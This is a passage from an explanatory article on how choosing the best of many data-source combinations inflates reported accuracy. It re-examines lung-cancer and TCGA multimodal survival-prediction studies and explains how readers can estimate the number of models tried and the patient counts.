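The inflation depends on how many combinations were about as good as the best one. Among the tree-based models, the three sources other than RNA scored only 0.54 to 0.62 on their own, so the eight combinations that include RNA may have been the only strong candidates. If these eight were equally good, the best score would be about 0.03 too high with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, and 0.05 too high with a correlation of 0.7. The true AUC of the winning combination would then be about 0.76 to 0.78. Treating all 88 multimodal models as equally good gives an inflation of 0.05 to 0.09, which is surely too high because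 many of them were worse. If the winning combination really is better than the others, the inflation could be below 0.03.

The gain of 0.06 over RNA alone is uncertain even before correcting for selection. Its 95% interval is about −0.04 to 0.16 if the correlation is 0.7, and about 0.00 to 0.12 if it is 0.9.

The paired tests do not establish the claim either. Captier and colleagues report that the best combination was significantly better than clinical data, scans or slides alone, but they do not list RNA among the sources it beat. RNA was the strongest single source, and the claim depends on that comparison. They ran the test in each of the 100 repeats and corrected for the number of repeats, but not for having picked the best of many combinations.

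The choice of algorithm also affects the comparison. Clinical data alone had an AUC of 0.59 with trees but 0.73 with a linear model. A hospital deciding whether to pay for RNA sequencing should compare the 0.81 with 0.73, which reduces the apparent gain from 0.22 to 0.08.

### Does agreement between methods answer the objection?

Captier and colleagues advise caution in interpreting their absolute scores because so few patients had complete data. They maintain that the comparison between combinations is still valuable, since the benefit of combining sources appeared with most strategies and also in averages.

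Agreement between strategies rules out the explanation that the benefit is specific to one algorithm. It is much weaker evidence against luck in the sample, because all the strategies used the same 77 patients. If RNA and clinical data happened to complement each other unusually well in those patients, most of the algorithms would benefit.

The multimodal side also had more attempts, with 11 combinations per strategy compared with four single sources. If all 15 were equally good and their errors equally correlated, a multimodal combination would come first 73% of the time. For one-year death, seven strategies had a combination that beat the best single-source model. A result that arises by chance with one strategy is likely to arise with the others too, so these are not seven independent confirmations.

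Trying more combinations does not inflate the averages, and for nearly every strategy and outcome, the average score rose with the number of sources. But larger combinations are again more likely to include the strongest source, here RNA. If every model with RNA had an AUC of 0.75 and every model without it had 0.60, the averages for one to four sources would be 0.64, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.75, even though no combination did better than RNA alone.

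Another problem is that the significance tests on these averages treat the eight strategies as separate observations. A small p-value therefore suggests that a ninth strategy would show the same trend, but it is weak evidence that the trend would hold in another 77 patients.

Part of the gain could also come from training on more patients rather than from the extra kinds of information. Only 134 patients had RNA measurements, while all 317 had clinical data, so the combined model learned from many more people than the RNA model did.

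### Other evidence from the lung-cancer study

The case for combining sources is even weaker for tumour progression within six months. Captier and colleagues tested 36 RNA signatures from earlier research on the same patients, and their best multimodal model beat only 33 of them. The other three, which use only RNA, did at least as well. The top score among 36 signatures is also partly luck, and the researchers chose each signature's direction of prediction to fit the data. Still, their own RNA model was not in the top ten for this outcome, so it was a poor measure of what RNA alone can do.

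An analysis of 265 patients, including many with missing data sources, gives the combined models more support. Of the 67 patients that a model using clinical data, slides and RNA placed in the highest-risk quarter, 35 died within a year, compared with 27 of the 67 that the best clinical model placed there. However, for each prediction task, only one to seven of the 56 multimodal models separated the risk groups better than the best clinical model, and the paper features the most successful one.

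Adding that model's score to the routine clinical variables improved the prediction of survival, with a p-value of 0.00001. The researchers had tested 352 ways of dividing patients by risk. Multiplying the p-value by 352 gives 0.004, so the result remains significant even after a strict correction. But the score includes clinical data, and some of the improvement may come from using those data better. When the researchers compared the score with the best single-source scores, the p-value was 0.011, which would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five candidates. It is therefore plausible that slides or RNA add something to routine clinical data, but the study cannot establish which source does so or by how much.

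A later, larger study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, tested a similar idea in 2,396 lung-cancer patients from six centres. In cross-validation, adding CT scans and tissue slides to clinical and blood data raised the AUC for two-year survival from 0.60 to 0.72 in the same patients. For patients on their first treatment, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.88 in the best case. These gains did not recur consistently in the held-out patients or in the external test patients from Chicago. The deep-learning models did not improve with extra sources, even in cross-validation.

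The larger study is not a direct replication, because it used CT instead of PET and a few gene mutations instead of RNA. It therefore did not test the source that mattered most in the smaller study. Few of its test patients had data from every source, so its failure to find a gain is only weak evidence against combining them. It does show that an advantage of 0.12 or even 0.20 in cross-validation can be hard to reproduce in new patients. The smaller study's advantage of 0.06 has not yet been tested in new patients.

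### Li and colleagues: 14 cancers and many winners

In the third study, Li and colleagues asked which molecular measurements are worth collecting. They compared five types: gene activity (mRNA), small RNAs that regulate genes (miRNA), chemical marks on DNA (methylation), mutations, and the number of copies of each gene. They tested all 31 combinations with five prediction methods on 14 cancer datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Every model also included clinical data.

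They used two scores, the C-index and the integrated Brier score. The C-index is the probability that the model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies sooner. The integrated Brier score measures the error in the predicted survival probabilities, so it also penalises a model that ranks patients well but gives them the wrong risks.

Combinations of one to three sources did best on average, and larger ones tended to do worse. The lasso, a regression method that drops weak variables, was a partial exception because its Brier score improved with more sources, though its C-index did not.

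The study's greatest strength is its 14 separate groups of patients. A source that scores well by luck in breast cancer is no more likely than any other to score well by luck in stomach cancer. To measure uncertainty, the study resampled datasets instead of patients, which is the right choice for a claim about cancers in general. It also limited the number of significance tests.

Selection still affects their main test. For each method, they compared the combination with the best average rank to the full set of five sources, and found a significant difference for every method except the lasso. The full set was fixed beforehand, but the winner was picked from 31 combinations after seeing their results. If all 31 were equally good, each would have an expected average rank of 16 over the 14 datasets, with a standard error of 2.4. The best one would still average about 11, so luck alone would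 usually give it a lead of about five ranks over the full set. An ordinary interval for the winner does not account for this.

A second test uses the best model in each dataset instead of one overall winner. By the Brier score, the best model used at most two sources in 11 of the 14 datasets. Of the 31 combinations, 15 have one or two sources, so if each were equally likely to win, a count of 11 or more would have a probability of 0.022. By the C-index, the count was 13, and the probability of 13 or more is 0.0006. (The published value, 0.00004, is the probability of 14 out of 14.) These p-values are probably still too small. Large combinations share most of their sources and get similar scores, while small ones differ more from one another. Even if all combinations were equally good, the small ones would come first, and last, more often than their share of the 31 would imply.

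The test of whether mRNA is especially useful has a similar weakness. Nearly all of the 30 highest-ranked models included mRNA, compared with about 15 expected by chance, and Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000006. The calculation assumes that the 155 models' results are independent. But 80 of them contain mRNA, and if mRNA happens to work well in these 14 datasets, all 80 score higher. The better argument for mRNA is that several earlier studies had already found it the most useful source, so the researchers did not discover it by searching their own results.

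### Why the best combination changed from cancer to cancer

The paper lists the best model for each cancer. By the Brier score, for example, the best model uses methylation for colon cancer and mutations for oesophageal cancer. Li and colleagues warn that these differences may reflect random variation, because several combinations often did about as well as the best one. The list may therefore be a poor guide to what to measure.

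Their table supports the warning. The same combination of sources ranks first on both scores for only one of the 14 cancers, pancreatic cancer, where the best source is mRNA alone. No cancer has the same best sources and prediction method on both scores. The scores measure different things, so some disagreement is natural, but if the best combinations suited their cancers for biological reasons, they should rank first on both scores more often than this.

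The colon-cancer dataset had 191 patients and only 17 deaths. If we treat the C-index as an AUC with a true value of 0.65, its standard error is about 0.075. The best of 155 equally good models would score about 0.06 too high, even if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. A hospital should not choose its tests for colon cancer based on that result.

The study's general conclusion, that measuring all five sources did not reliably improve predictions, is safer because it does not depend on any winning score being accurate. It also fits earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite, in which subsets of the molecular sources did better than the full set. It is less clear that extra sources make predictions worse, since the evidence for that comes partly from comparing the full set with a selected winner.

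The study also doesn't show that any molecular source is necessary. The researchers left out models that use only clinical data, because the clinical variables in these datasets differ from those available elsewhere. They note that in an earlier large comparison, such models could outperform those with molecular data. The finding that "mRNA is usually enough" therefore means only that it's usually enough to match the other molecular combinations.

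The researchers published the scores of every combination, so others could run a further test without training any models. They could choose the best combination on 13 cancers, score it on the fourteenth, and repeat this until each cancer has been left out once. The result would estimate how well a general recommendation works for a cancer that wasn't used to make it.

### When a paper omits the count or the group sizes

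Many papers give less information than these three. Rheude and colleagues surveyed the papers behind recent fusion methods and found that 82% included single-source baselines, but only 21% had error bars and 11% used cross-validation. No paper reported a significance test or tuned the methods the way Rheude and colleagues considered necessary for a fair comparison.

They also re-examined one of the methods, AUG, on a dataset of actors expressing emotions. The usual split has training and test sets but no validation set, so researchers choose their models on the test data. The same actors also appear in both sets. With separate actors and equal tuning, AUG lost its lead over the simple fusion model. A reader could have found a clue to this problem in the description of the split, but not in the original ranking.

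If a paper doesn't report how many models it tested, a reader can often work out a minimum. Suppose a paper reports an AUC of 0.85 for the best combination drawn from five sources, and its methods section mentions three algorithms and two fusion methods. The five single sources need no fusion, and the 26 larger combinations can each use either method, which makes 57 models per algorithm and 171 in total. Settings, preprocessing options and abandoned attempts would add to that.

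The data source available for the fewest patients limits the group size. If only 60 patients had gene expression data, combinations that include it can have been tested on at most 60 people. With 20 positives among them, a true AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07. The best score among 171 equally good models would be roughly 0.06 too high if the correlation between models is 0.9, and 0.10 too high if it is 0.7. The reported 0.85 could easily belong to a model with a true AUC between 0.75 and 0.79.

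Readers can sometimes infer the group size from published numbers. An accuracy of 91.7% could be 11 out of 12, or 22 out of 24. A confidence interval is more informative. The two-year survival model in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* had an AUC of 0.72 with an interval of 0.64 to 0.80, which implies a standard error of 0.04. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, that corresponds to about 155 patients if half of them survived, and more if the outcomes were less balanced. This estimate is valid only if the interval reflects the sampling of patients. An error bar from repeated splits of the same data would make the group look much larger than it was.

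If the reader can reconstruct neither figure, the winning score is best treated as an optimistic limit, and the winning configuration as a candidate to test in the next study. Reporting guidelines do not ask for the number of configurations, so an omission is not evidence that the researchers hid anything.

A missing count of the combinations tried matters less if the paper reports that no combination did better than notes alone. A large unreported search makes that claim stronger, because every extra attempt was another chance for a combination to score higher by luck. The group size is still essential, since a study of 15 patients could miss a large benefit however many models were tried.
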